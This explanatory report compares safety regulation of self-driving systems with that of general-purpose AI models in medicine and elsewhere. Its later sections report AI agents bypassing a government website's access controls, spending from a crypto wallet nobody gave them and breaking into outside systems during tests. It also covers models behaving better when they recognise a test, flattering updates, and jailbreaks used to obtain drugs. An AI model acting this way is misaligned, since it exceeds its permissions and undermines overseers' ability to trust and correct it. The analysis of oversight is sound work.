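Some members of the US Congress want to borrow part of the approach. The SELF DRIVE Act of 2026, a House bill, would require manufacturers to prepare a safety case for an automated driving system. It would also raise the number of vehicles exempt from federal standards that each manufacturer can sell from 2,500 to 90,000 a year, which would help companies that build cars without pedals. A House subcommittee approved the bill in February 2026, but the full committee, the whole House and the Senate still had to vote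 on it. The bill would not introduce type approval, so manufacturers could sell the cars before any authority had accepted the safety case.

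## Driving systems built on general-purpose models

The software in Uber's 2018 test car worked in stages. One module recognised objects, another predicted where they would go, and a third planned the car's path. Engineers designed the interfaces between modules by hand, usually as a list of objects with a position, speed and class for each. By 2026 several developers had replaced most of the modules with a few large neural networks. Some built these networks on general-purpose models that had learned from ordinary images and text before being trained on any driving data.

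### From modules to one network

Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) describes how the industry once used separate modules for detecting pedestrians, tracking cars and recognizing when a light turned green. Waymo calls the result "modular spaghetti" that nobody can maintain at scale.

Modules also discard information. If a detector outputs only "pedestrian, 20 metres ahead, standing", the planner doesn't receive the information that the person is leaning forward to step off the kerb. An end-to-end system turns sensor data into a path using networks trained together to reduce errors in the final path. Such a system can use the person's posture even if no engineer thought to include it in the object list.

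End-to-end networks learn mainly by imitating recorded human driving, which includes few examples of rare dangers. *Alpamayo-R1* (2025), a paper from the chip company NVIDIA, describes these networks as fragile in such situations. Developers therefore turned to vision-language models, which learn from huge collections of pictures and text and can describe what a picture shows. Such a model may recognise a police officer's hand signals even if hardly any driving recordings include them. Researchers call it a vision-language-action model if it also produces a path for the car.

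### What Waymo, NVIDIA and Wayve built

Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes a foundation model with two parts that interpret sensor data. The fast part combines data from cameras, lidar and radar. The slower part is a vision-language model, trained using Google's Gemini, that checks camera images for unusual situations. For example, if a vehicle is on fire beside a physically clear lane, this model can prompt the car to turn round. A decoder uses the output of both parts to predict what other road users will do, draw maps and propose paths.

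The full model is too big to run in a car, so Waymo trains smaller "student" models to imitate it, a technique called distillation. The student models run on board, along with a separate layer that checks their proposed paths. Waymo says that vision-language models are too slow for real-time control and are poor at spatial reasoning, so a faster part of the system handles split-second reactions.

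NVIDIA's Alpamayo is a family of vision-language-action models that anyone can download. The first version, with 10 billion parameters, takes video from four cameras, the car's recent motion and optional text. It first writes a short explanation, for example that the car should move right because a stopped lorry blocks the left side. A second network then uses the camera data and the explanation to produce a path of 64 points covering the next 6.4 seconds.

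NVIDIA trained the model on 80,000 hours of driving from 25 countries, then fine-tuned it on 700,000 video segments with explanations attached. A final stage of reinforcement learning rewarded the model for explanations that another model graded highly, for good paths, and for explanations that matched the paths. Alpamayo 1.5 went through this final stage, but the public version of Alpamayo-R1 did not.

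People wrote or checked roughly a tenth of the explanations used to train Alpamayo, and models such as GPT-5 wrote most of the rest. Both inferred a driver's reasons from recordings of what the driver did. Alpamayo therefore learned to write reasons that would make sense to an observer, which is different from reporting how it chose its own path.

The latest version, Alpamayo 2 Super, has 34 billion parameters and was trained on about 115,000 hours of driving. According to NVIDIA's fact sheet *LLM Info*, it needed about 76 gigabytes of memory in testing, more than the 64 gigabytes in NVIDIA's in-car computer. Developers are supposed to distill it into smaller models that run in the car. NVIDIA expects the first production vehicles with such models around late 2026 or early 2027.

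The British company Wayve says its end-to-end model runs entirely on the car's computer and needs no high-definition maps, according to DM News' *Wayve secures $1.5bn to scale global autonomy platform*. Wayve trained the model on data from more than 70 countries, according to a funding announcement published by Ontario Teachers' Pension Plan. Futurum Group's *Wayve and Uber Put British AI on London's Roads* reports that the two companies began supervised rides in London on 3 September 2026. Private cars with the software are due in 2027 and will at first require a driver to supervise, according to The Robot Report.

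### Fewer places to state a requirement

With separate modules, a safety engineer can require the detector to miss at most one pedestrian in a thousand at 30 metres, and the planner to brake for every person reported in the car's path. The engineer can test the detector on recorded images and the planner on invented lists of objects, without driving the car.

A pure end-to-end network has no separate detector output or planner input, so engineers can only state what the whole car must do and have to test it in complete scenes, where braking changes what the cameras record next. Waymo's networks exchange learned signals that people cannot read, but they still output objects and road layout in a form that other software can check, so engineers can set requirements for the object list. But the car's path may also depend on the learned signals, so a correct object list does not guarantee a safe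 path.

### Finding the part that failed

After the Uber crash, investigators could establish when the software changed its classification of Elaine Herzberg and what path it predicted for her each time. *Hierarchical Fault Localization for Autonomous Driving Systems* (2026) automates this kind of inquiry. The method lines up the recorded outputs of all modules, finds the moment when the car broke a rule, and tests which module's error best explains the failure. The first odd output may not be the cause, since one module's error can spread to the next.

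This method needs modules, but for end-to-end networks researchers can instead estimate how much each part of the input influenced the output, a technique called attribution. *Can Attribution Predict Planning Errors?* (2026) tests whether attribution can warn of path errors and collisions in three end-to-end planners. Attribution can point to a camera or an area of the image, but an engineer still has to find out whether the network misread that area or read it correctly and planned badly.

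NVIDIA says that comparing Alpamayo's explanations with the paths it plans makes it easier to diagnose whether a failure began in perception, reasoning or action, but this works only if the path depends on the explanation.

Manalu, Wazir and colleagues (2026) tested this at the South Korean university KAIST in *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals*. They erased the object that a model had named as its reason, such as a stopped lorry, from the camera images and ran the model again. They prepared such images for 157 objects named by Alpamayo 1.5, 164 named by Alpamayo-R1 and 104 named by AutoVLA, a research model.

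The new explanations no longer cited the erased objects, but the paths did not always match the explanations. In one case, Alpamayo 1.5's explanation changed from nudging right to nudging left after the edit, while its path stayed about the same. An engineer who relied on the text would look for the fault in the wrong place. Manalu and colleagues do not report how often these mismatches occurred.

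### Do the explanations affect the driving?

In a second experiment, Manalu and colleagues kept the images unchanged and edited the explanations. They reversed the stated decision, replaced it with one from another scene, deleted the text or replaced the text with dots. They measured how far the path moved, subtracted the movement caused by a harmless rewording and, for scale, compared the result with the effect of blanking the cameras.

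Rewriting the decision moved Alpamayo 1.5's path by an average of 0.64 metres, the largest effect of any edit on this model. This was 19 percent of the effect of blanking the cameras, which is a demanding comparison. The end of the path moved by 2.1 metres, which could matter a great deal on a road.

By contrast, the paths planned by AutoVLA and another research model, ORION, depended on having some text but hardly on its meaning. Deleting the text or replacing it with dots changed the paths, on average, about 16 percent as much as altering the camera input did, while altering the text's meaning changed them only 3 percent as much.

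Manalu and colleagues also checked unedited explanations that mentioned going left or right.

| Model and test data | Explanations stating left or right | Paths that ended on the stated side |
|---|---|---|
| AutoVLA, DriveLM | 202 | 187 (93%) |
| AutoVLA, PhysicalAI-AV | 74 | 66 (89%) |
| Alpamayo-R1, PhysicalAI-AV | 121 | 59 (49%) |
| Alpamayo 1.5, PhysicalAI-AV | 155 | 71 (46%) |

The Alpamayo models did no better than chance, but the test may be unfair to them. It uses only the path's endpoint, and Alpamayo's manoeuvres include small nudges after which the car returns to its original position. On a road that bends right, a car that has nudged left around an obstacle can still end up to the right of where it started.

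AutoVLA's high score also does not show that its text determines its path. The model receives a driving instruction, which could determine both. Its text and path usually matched, but changing the meaning of the text had little effect on the path. NVIDIA's reported 37 percent improvement in consistency between text and action after reinforcement learning has the same limitation.

Nguyen, Guo and colleagues at Uber (2026) report a similar contrast in *VLADriveBench*, using a driving simulator. ORION's explanations generally matched its speed changes better than Alpamayo's did. The researchers also fed ORION an explanation that made it plan to brake, which shortened its planned path over three seconds by 0.44 metres. The same words in random order shortened it by 0.43 metres, and the word "depicts" repeated many times shortened it by 0.85 metres.

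Alpamayo 1.5 responded to the meaning of inserted text. On an empty road, false text about a car ahead made it travel 20 metres less in 5.9 seconds than it did without the text. The researchers then placed obstacles in the simulation and inserted text saying the road was clear. The car hit a pedestrian near the kerb in all four trials and a pedestrian in the middle of the lane in three of four, but it stopped for a stationary car every time. Without the false text, it stopped for every obstacle.

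Nguyen and colleagues treat the size of these effects as an upper limit. Alpamayo was trained on real video, so the simulator's artificial images probably weakened its vision and gave the text more influence. That may explain why the text seems to matter more here than in the KAIST study, which used real recordings. Both studies found that Alpamayo 1.5 responded to the text's meaning more consistently than Alpamayo-R1, probably because of its extra reinforcement learning.

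If the text controls the car, a false sentence can make it hit someone. Giving the text less influence reduces that risk, but then investigators cannot rely on it to explain what the car did. Nguyen and colleagues suggest catching false statements before they reach the path planner, or limiting their influence on decisions that affect safety.

In *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?*, Foutter, Cercola and colleagues (2026), a team that includes an NVIDIA researcher, tried to improve explanations through training. An annotator first compared Alpamayo's explanations before and after reinforcement learning in 200 scenes. The paths often improved even where the explanations had stayed the same or become worse. The researchers then built a critic that checks whether an explanation fits the scene, is coherent and matches the path, and they used its scores as a reward.

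Foutter and colleagues' measure of faithfulness was 4 percent higher than with an existing method that rewards agreement between text and action, and 18 percent higher than with rewarding accurate paths alone. But they acknowledge that a network can pass every consistency check and still compute its path without using the explanation.

NVIDIA says the explanations can support safety arguments under ISO/PAS 8800, the standard for AI in road vehicles. Developers who use them in safety arguments should repeat the editing tests on the distilled student model that runs in the car. Results for the teacher model do not show whether a student model produces explanations or whether those explanations affect its driving.

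### Validators and conventional fallbacks

Waymo argues that a pure end-to-end system risks failures that nobody can explain. Its head of onboard software, Srikanth Thirumalai, says that "even the best AI models with trillions of parameters still hallucinate", as quoted in Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (2026). Waymo has a commercial interest in this argument because several rivals use end-to-end systems.

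Waymo's answer is an onboard layer that checks every proposed path against physical limits and traffic laws. Unlike openpilot's short, readable checker, this layer uses AI. That allows its checks to account for the road ahead, but engineers also have to show that the AI's outputs are sound. Waymo calls the layer independent, but the foundation model's decoder also produces signals for checking paths. If the checker relies on those signals, the model and the checker could both miss the same pedestrian.

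Waymo's low crash rate is evidence that its system as a whole is safe, but it doesn't show how much the checker contributes. To show that, Waymo would have to publish how many dangerous paths the checker stops and how many safe ones it blocks. Neither of its two accounts gives these figures, so its claim that the checker helps is based on the design, without published measurements.

NVIDIA uses conventional software as a backup in the Mercedes-Benz CLA. An end-to-end network does most of the driving, and a "classical safety stack" runs in parallel. NVIDIA's full system also includes a "policy and safety evaluator", according to Constellation Research's *A look at how Mercedes Benz, Nvidia collaborated on autonomous vehicles*. The backup helps only if the system can detect when the network is wrong, and conventional software may be weakest in the unusual scenes where the network is most likely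 to fail. The backup's safety benefit is a design claim, and evidence for it would include how often the backup took over and whether it prevented a crash.

### Simulators that learn from driving

Developers also test their cars in simulations generated by neural networks. A learned simulator can generate camera and lidar data, and the reactions of other drivers, for scenes that nobody has recorded. NVIDIA (2026) announced one for rare situations, and Waymo says it simulates tens of billions of miles.

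The simulation has to be closed-loop, meaning that each of the test car's actions affects what happens next. If engineers only replay a recording, the traffic doesn't respond when the test car changes lanes, so a path that looks good in the replay can still lead to a collision.

The main risk is that the simulator makes the same mistakes as the driving software. Waymo uses the same foundation model to build its driving software, its simulator and the "critic" that grades them. Waymo says the critic keeps the driving software from "grading its own homework", but if the shared model has learned too little about children running out between parked cars, all three may have that gap.

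Running more simulated miles does not correct a simulator that gets the frequency of dangerous events wrong. As a made-up example, suppose children run into the road once every 10,000 miles in reality but once every 100,000 miles in the simulator. The simulator will produce a tenth as many crashes involving these children per mile as it should, even after a billion miles.

The Alpamayo-R1 tests show how limited a simulator can be. NVIDIA reconstructed scenes from recorded drives, but the other road users followed their recorded paths and could not react to the car. NVIDIA also excluded any failure in which the car strayed more than four metres from its original path, because the generated images became unreliable at that distance.

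To use a simulator as safety evidence, a company would have to check its predictions of crashes and near misses against what happens on the road. Waymo makes such comparisons when it releases software to a few cars first. But its two accounts of the foundation model don't include the size of the simulator's errors, so outsiders cannot tell how much to rely on simulated miles.

### Are they better in rare scenes?

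Some measurements support this claim. In difficult recorded scenes, a small version of Alpamayo-R1 that wrote explanations had an average path error of 0.87 metres, compared with 0.99 metres for one that produced only paths. However, a car can follow only one path, and NVIDIA calculated these errors from the best of six proposed paths.

In closed-loop simulation, the version with explanations left the road in 11 percent of scenes instead of 17 percent, and had close encounters with other road users in 3 percent instead of 4. NVIDIA used only 75 scenes, so these differences amount to about five scenes and one scene. The distance between at-fault failures hardly changed, at 0.87 kilometres compared with 0.86. NVIDIA's fact sheet describes the 35 percent improvement as a reduction in close encounters, but the paper reports it as a reduction in leaving the road.

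In later tests on 913 scenes, Alpamayo 2 Super averaged 1.50 ± 0.13 kilometres between failures, and Alpamayo 1.5 averaged 1.37 ± 0.10. The ranges overlap, so it is uncertain whether Alpamayo 2 Super, which is more than three times as large, performs better.

NVIDIA also tested how well models explain unfamiliar driving scenes. The general-purpose model GPT-5.5 scored 0.502, ahead of Alpamayo 2 Super at 0.433. General knowledge helps a model describe an unfamiliar scene, but this test does not measure whether the model would drive through it safely.

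Foutter and colleagues used edited images to create rare situations. Their model, trained with the critic, was 1.6 times as responsive to the changes as an existing model. This is better evidence that explanations can help in unfamiliar scenes, though these tests were also artificial.

Wayve says its software drove on real roads in more than 500 cities in Europe, North America and Japan without first being adapted to any of them. That suggests it can cope with unfamiliar streets, but does not show how often it fails. To judge how safely it drove, outsiders would need to know the distance covered and the number of times a safety driver had to take over.

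## General-purpose models in medicine and other safety-critical work

A driving system built on a language model still only drives, and its engineers can list the roads where it will operate. People use general-purpose models such as ChatGPT and Claude for thousands of tasks, including some in which a mistake can injure someone. Medicine is the closest comparison to cars because the United States already regulates medical software and Utah has begun to let AI systems write prescriptions.

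The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) reviews most moderate- and high-risk medical devices before they go on sale, whereas NHTSA lets carmakers certify their own cars. With some exceptions, software counts as a device if its maker intends it for diagnosis or treatment.

### Approving a range of updates in advance

A manufacturer that makes a significant change to a device must normally submit a new application to the FDA. That rule works better for hip implants than for neural networks that engineers want to retrain every few months. In December 2022 Congress therefore let the FDA approve a predetermined change control plan along with the device. The law firm Ropes & Gray (2024) explains that the manufacturer describes the updates it expects to make and can later release them without a new application. The FDA's current guidance is *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined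 Change Control Plan* (2025).

In the plan, the manufacturer lists the changes, sets out how it will make and test each one, and assesses the benefits and risks. For example, a company that sells software to flag possible pneumonia on chest X-rays might want to retrain it as hospitals buy new scanners. Its plan might require each new version to detect at least 95 percent of cases on images the training team has never used, and at least 92 percent for every type of scanner. A version that detects 96 percent of cases overall but only 85 percent on portable scanners would fail, and the company would have to keep the old version or file an ordinary application.

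The FDA thus sees the pass mark before anybody knows whether the next version will reach it. The car rules have no close equivalent: UL 4600 has no pass mark, Waymo keeps its thresholds private, and under UN Regulation 156 the manufacturer judges after each change whether the old approval tests still cover the car. In both medicine and driving, though, a fixed test catches only the regressions that somebody thought to test for.

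In *Small Change*, Baumhardt (2025) says the most noteworthy difference between the draft and final guidance is the title, which now refers to AI instead of machine learning. This changes little for generative models, which produce text or images, because engineers build them with machine learning anyway. A generative model can have a change control plan, but only as part of a medical device, and the conditions are poorly suited to it. The device must keep its intended use, and the manufacturer must describe each change specifically enough to test it. The pneumonia software gives one of two answers, so a test set can measure its errors. A model that writes a report on the same X-ray might name the right disease but also refer to an earlier scan that never took place. The guidance has no separate rules for such models, so the manufacturer has to persuade reviewers that its tests cover free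 text.

The FDA usually doesn't review a general-purpose chatbot if the developer doesn't market it for diagnosis or treatment, even if many people ask it about their symptoms.

### Utah's prescribing pilots

According to Gizmodo, states regulate medical practice within their borders, and an AI that renews prescriptions would technically come under their rules. In December 2025 Utah let the start-up Doctronic use AI to renew prescriptions for 190 common drugs. Axios' *Utah permits nation's first AI drug prescriptions* (2026) reports that the pilot excludes painkillers, injectables and drugs for attention deficit disorder, and that a human doctor must write the first prescription. The Utah Department of Commerce's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* also bars the AI from changing a patient's treatment plan.

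On 5 October 2026 Utah went further and approved a pilot in which an AI from the company Nolla Health writes new acne prescriptions without a doctor's visit (Becker's Hospital Review, 2026, *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions*). The AI can choose only from a short list of treatments that patients apply to the skin. A physician approves every prescription for the first 100 patients. For the next 400, a physician reviews the AI's decisions afterwards, and from then on checks a weekly sample.

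The short list works like an operational design domain, and the three stages resemble Waymo's practice of releasing software to a few cars first. The evidence from each stage can be calculated in the same way as for miles driven without a death. If the AI makes a serious error in a share *p* of cases, the chance of no serious errors in 100 cases is (1 − *p*)^100. That is 5 percent when *p* is 2.95 percent, so 100 cases without a serious error rule out only error rates above about 3 percent, with 95 percent confidence.

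| Cases without a serious error | Error rates ruled out at 95% confidence |
|---|---|
| 100 | Above 3% |
| 250 | Above 1.2% |
| 500 | Above 0.6% |
| 1,250 | Above 0.24% |

An AI that makes a serious error with one patient in a hundred would have a 37 percent chance of completing the hundred-patient first stage without making any. This may be acceptable for acne creams, since most mistakes would cause irritated skin or a wasted month. But the list only limits what the AI can prescribe, and a patient may have a more serious condition. Someone whose "acne" is an early skin cancer could lose valuable time, and a hundred patients are too few to show how the AI handles such rare cases.

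The calculation also assumes that the physician notices every error. A physician who has agreed with the AI 80 times in a row may read the next case less carefully, which is another form of automation complacency. If the physician catches four errors in five, 100 cases with no errors found rule out only rates above 3.7 percent. Checking a weekly sample reveals errors even more slowly. Suppose the AI writes 500 prescriptions a week, one in a thousand is seriously wrong, and the physician reads 50 of the 500. The AI would make a serious error every two weeks on average, and the physician would come across one about every 20 weeks.

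Doctronic's pilot starts with a larger number of physician reviews, though accounts differ. Dinsmore's *The Chatbot Will See You Now* describes a physician checking the first 250 renewals in each class of drug, then a random sample of about 10 percent. Stanford Health Policy's *Utah Steps into Autonomous AI Medicine with Prescription Renewal Pilot Program* describes reviews of 250 patients in real time and of the next 1,000 afterwards. If the 250 covered all 190 drugs together, rather than each class separately, physicians would have checked one or two renewals of a typical drug before the AI worked alone.

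Supervision of Nolla loosens in stages as the number of patients grows. Unless Utah restarts the count when the company changes its model, a new version could start at the loosest stage because of an earlier version's record. A change control plan would suit this case well. It could require every new version to match the physicians on a fixed set of past patients before it is used with new ones.

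Nobody yet knows who pays if Doctronic's AI gets a prescription wrong. Michelle Mello, a health law professor at Stanford, says in Marketplace's *Utah is experimenting with a new role for AI* (2026) that courts have not decided whether the company has the same responsibility as a doctor who signs a prescription. Doctronic says it has malpractice insurance for its AI.

### What the developers' risk reports argue

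A hospital that buys a medical product built on a general-purpose model might look for a safety case from the model's developer. The closest document is a risk report, in which the developer argues that its models are unlikely to cause a catastrophe. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, covers misalignment (a model acting on aims its developer did not intend), the automation of AI research, and chemical and biological weapons, but not drug-dosing errors. The hospital would therefore have to make its own case that the product's doses are safe.

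But the misalignment part is structured much like a safety case. It has eight numbered claims, some with supporting claims, and a list of limitations. The third claim is that severe, pervasive misalignment that nobody has noticed is "very unlikely". Four arguments support it: experience with earlier Anthropic models, experiments in which the company tried to train misaligned models, an analysis of how it trained the current ones, and tests of their behaviour.

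Each of the four arguments supports only "unlikely" or "somewhat unlikely", so the stronger conclusion depends on combining them. Suppose each line of evidence would look reassuring 20 percent of the time even if the model were misaligned. If the four were independent, all of them would look reassuring only 0.16 percent of the time. But a model that behaves better when it recognises a test could make several of them misleading at once, and the figure would then be much closer to 20 percent. Safety engineers have the same worry when a neural network and its monitor share a power supply. Anthropic lists the risk from test recognition among the report's limitations, saying that awareness of evaluations may be more common than the company believes.

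Car regulators faced a version of this problem in 2015, when Volkswagen admitted that software in its diesel cars detected emissions tests and reduced pollution during them. Engineers had written that software and investigators could find it in the code, but nobody can look up the equivalent in a language model's weights.

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, reviewed the misalignment argument in October. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed as a best guess that the risk was low, mainly because they thought the models were not yet capable enough to do catastrophic harm. They gave less credit to Anthropic's safeguards and training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk.

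A safety argument based on what a model cannot do no longer holds when the next model can do it. In *Safety Cases*, Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues (2024) call this an inability argument and expect developers to need other kinds as their models improve. The car equivalent would be to call a robotaxi safe because it cannot exceed 10 mph, which holds only until someone installs a more powerful motor.

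METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) reached a similarly mixed conclusion in November. METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low, but thought those models might already have crossed Anthropic's own early warning threshold. According to the risk report, Anthropic has also updated its safety policy's threshold for automated research since the previous report. The new threshold may well be better, but outsiders can judge that only from the reasons for the change, which is why NHTSA asked Tesla to explain every change to its warning threshold.

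### How independent the reviewers are

Under federal law, NHTSA can demand Tesla's data and fine the company if it refuses, whereas METR works by agreement. Jurkovic and colleagues based their October review solely on Anthropic's internal version of the report, and Anthropic had the right to veto or redact the result. Anthropic made no redactions, and METR changed minor wording and some details of its methods but no conclusions.

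Access has since improved. Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it had begun giving a METR team access similar to an employee's, and said that evaluators should hold no equity in the company they assess. METR used deeper access for its November work, including *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). For that assessment, Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it could help rival developers. METR could disclose the redactions and describe some of the redacted evidence in general terms.

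The result resembles the public file on Tesla's Full Self-Driving, where outsiders can read the questions but few of the answers. However, NHTSA can reject a claim of confidentiality, while METR had agreed to let Anthropic make the final decision. Protecting trade secrets is reasonable, but if an evaluator has no power to publish its best evidence, readers have to take its conclusions on trust.

Outside review has changed what companies publish. In May, METR (2026) found that Anthropic's February report did not adequately support its conclusion about automated research, and said it expected Anthropic to revise the public version. Uber published a safety case framework in 2019 without comparable review.

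### Incidents, and who has to report them

In September 2026 OpenAI began publishing cases in which its models had acted against the company's wishes. It released *Our framework for reporting model misalignment* with six reports, and had published 19 by 16 October. In one case that OpenAI rated critical, an agent (a model that carries out tasks on its own) bypassed a government website's access controls and downloaded 24 years of data on hospital beds. The agent's written reasoning included repeated doubts about whether this was ethical. The automated grader that scored the task did not consistently flag the behaviour, and marked some of the responses correct.

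In another case, on 26 June, a model spent cryptocurrency from a wallet that its testers had not given it, and OpenAI did not discover this until September. *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (Forlini, 2026) reports that most of the 19 incidents happened in May or June and came to light months later. A five-day deadline like NHTSA's would not have helped, because it starts when the company learns of the event. As with Tesla's late crash reports, the delay began because the company did not know what its product had done.

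Misbehaviour by an AI agent may look like ordinary work until someone reads the log, so it can be harder to detect than a car crash, which the car's computer records. Anthropic searched for such cases after its Claude models, which had been told they were in a simulation, broke into outside companies' systems during security tests. A scan of about 141,000 transcripts found three incidents. The scan had left out some relevant transcripts, which Anthropic noticed only while assembling material for METR, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026). Those transcripts contained a fourth incident, from seven months earlier.

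Anthropic then scanned 481 million transcripts, had Claude examine the 9.2 million that looked suspicious, more than any human team could read, and found nothing else as serious. But Claude was reviewing the work of Claude models and may share their blind spots, just as Waymo's critic might share those of Waymo's driving software.

OpenAI's disclosures are voluntary. The laws that do require incident reports mostly cover narrower or more severe events.

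| Rules | Who reports | What they report | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| FDA device reporting | Device manufacturers | Deaths, serious injuries, and malfunctions that could cause them | 30 days, or 5 working days if urgent action is needed |
| California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026 | Developers of the most advanced models | Catastrophic harm; injuries from stolen or uncontrolled models; some cases of a model deceiving its developer | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger |
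| New York's RAISE Act, due to take effect in January 2027 | Large developers of such models | Similar events | 72 hours |
| EU AI Act | Providers of the most capable general-purpose models | Deaths, serious harm to health, major security breaches and disruption of critical infrastructure | "Without undue delay"; 2 to 15 days under the code of practice |

Suppose a general chatbot recommends ten times the right dose of a drug and the user dies. The California law probably doesn't apply, because nobody stole the model or lost control of it. The FDA's rules apply only if the chatbot is a medical device. The European rules cover the death if the developer finds out about it and the model helped to cause it. In the United States, the developer may not have to report the death, even though a robotaxi company must report a crash that breaks a cyclist's wrist.

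Misbehaviour that injures nobody can also fail to fit any reporting category. The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks* points out that the European code's deadlines for security breaches and serious harm did not clearly apply when AI agents filled a German wiki in 2026. OpenAI had signed the code, and Reuters reported that the company's leaders had known about the incident for weeks. NHTSA's order has a similar gap for near misses, which matter even more for agents because most of the published cases so far are near misses.

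### Where the comparison with cars holds

Missy Cummings, the engineering professor who testified against Tesla in Florida, compared driving networks with language models in *What Self-Driving Cars Tell Us About AI Risks* (2023), after a period as a safety adviser at NHTSA. She argues that both make statistical guesses, one about what an object is and the other about which word comes next. Neither can judge whether a guess makes sense, and their designers can't predict how they will fail. She gives phantom braking as an example from driving. She also warns that models need maintenance as the world changes.

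General-purpose models also have regressions. On 25 April 2025 OpenAI released an update that made ChatGPT flatter its users and endorse their doubts and impulses. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that the new version had done well in OpenAI's standard tests and in trials with a small group of users. Some expert testers had felt that something was slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for flattery and released the update anyway. It began withdrawing the update three days later. Waymo's school bus fault arose in much the same way, from a change that presumably looked like an improvement, and Waymo had no test that would have caught it. OpenAI undid its mistake in days, while Waymo took eight weeks, because OpenAI could go back to the old version everywhere at once.

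Foreseeable misuse is also a problem for chatbots. Developers warn that chatbots can be wrong and that users should consult a doctor, just as Tesla told drivers to keep their hands on the wheel. If millions of people ask about medicines anyway, the warning describes only the behavior the developer wants. In the Autopilot case, NHTSA took the position that a company must design for the drivers it actually has. Complacency is also a risk, since people may stop checking a chatbot that is usually right.

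Koopman draws the analogy more narrowly in *Embodied AI Safety* (2025), which applies the experience with self-driving cars to AI that controls machines in the physical world. That includes hospital robots and infusion pumps, for which engineers can still define a task, an environment and a way to stop, but not chatbots that tell patients what medicine to take.

Developers also share Waymo's problem of judging a new version by the record of older ones. Anthropic uses experience with earlier models as evidence about its latest. Waymo has a better basis for this because its cars keep doing the same job, whereas a new language model may be able to do things no earlier one could. Anthropic lists sudden changes in capability among the limits of its argument.

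### Where it breaks down

Heidy Khlaaf, a safety engineer, argues in *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* (2023) that nobody can assess the safety of a general-purpose model as a whole, because it has no defined conditions of use. Hazard analysis requires a list of functions and situations, and a model that answers any question has no such list. Khlaaf proposes borrowing the operational design domain from cars and defining one for each application. Utah did roughly this with its short list of acne treatments. The objection is therefore strong against a safety case for a model but much weaker against one for a product, provided the product refuses everything outside its domain.

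General-purpose models also have no equivalent of crashes per million miles. Anthropic's search gave a rate of one incident in 47,000 transcripts (three in 141,000) or one in 120 million (four in 481 million), depending on which transcripts were counted. Both figures are correct, but the second includes many transcripts in which the model had little chance of doing harm. Even with a good unit, there would be no human rate for comparison, because no person does all the jobs that a model does. A single medical task is easier to compare, because researchers can give the same patients' records to doctors and to the AI and have specialists judge both sets of answers without knowing which is which.

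A robotaxi company controls its software, cars and maps, and can take its fleet off the road. A clinic that rents a general-purpose model can't inspect the training data or correct the weights, and the developer may replace the version that the clinic tested. The developer may not even know that a clinic is using the model for prescriptions. Carmakers also depend on suppliers, as the Takata recalls showed, but they can write a specification for an air bag inflator and reject a batch that doesn't meet it. Clinics could ask for contracts that fix the model version and require notice of changes. Until courts answer Mello's question about liability, clinics and developers have little reason to agree on who carries the risk.

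Deliberate misuse is the hardest problem to solve with methods borrowed from the car industry. Carmakers' hazard analyses cover drivers who are careless, tired or overconfident, and separate security standards deal with attackers. Gizmodo reports that people can trick AI systems into breaking their rules, even with poetry, and that patients with an addiction might use such tricks to obtain drugs. Utah's exclusion of addictive drugs removes most of that incentive. For a general model, a low failure rate offers less protection than it seems to, because attackers can search for failures in a way that pedestrians don't with cars. If one attempt in 100,000 gets past the safeguards and attempts are independent, someone who automates 100,000 attempts has a 63 percent chance of succeeding at least once.

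In *Safety Co-option and Compromised National Security* (2025), Khlaaf and Sarah Myers West accuse AI companies and AI safety organisations of "safety revisionism", or replacing established safety methods and terms with vague ones of their own. They point out that society settled how much risk to accept from nuclear power before engineers argued that a plant met the limit, whereas AI developers choose their own limits. Buhl, Sett and colleagues take the opposite view in *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024), arguing that developers and governments can adapt safety cases to AI even though much of the research behind them is still missing. Khlaaf and West are right about the limits, but the same complaint applies to cars, where SOTIF and UL 4600 also let the manufacturer decide how much risk is acceptable.

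Safety cases have a mixed record even in industries that have used them for decades. The safety researcher Nancy Leveson warned in *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation* (2011) that people who set out to argue that a system is safe tend to look for evidence that it is. In 2006 a Nimrod, a British military aircraft with a safety case, caught fire over Afghanistan and all 14 people aboard died. Charles Haddon-Cave, the lawyer who led the official review, found in 2009 that those who prepared the safety case had assumed the aircraft was safe anyway, because the type had flown successfully for 30 years.
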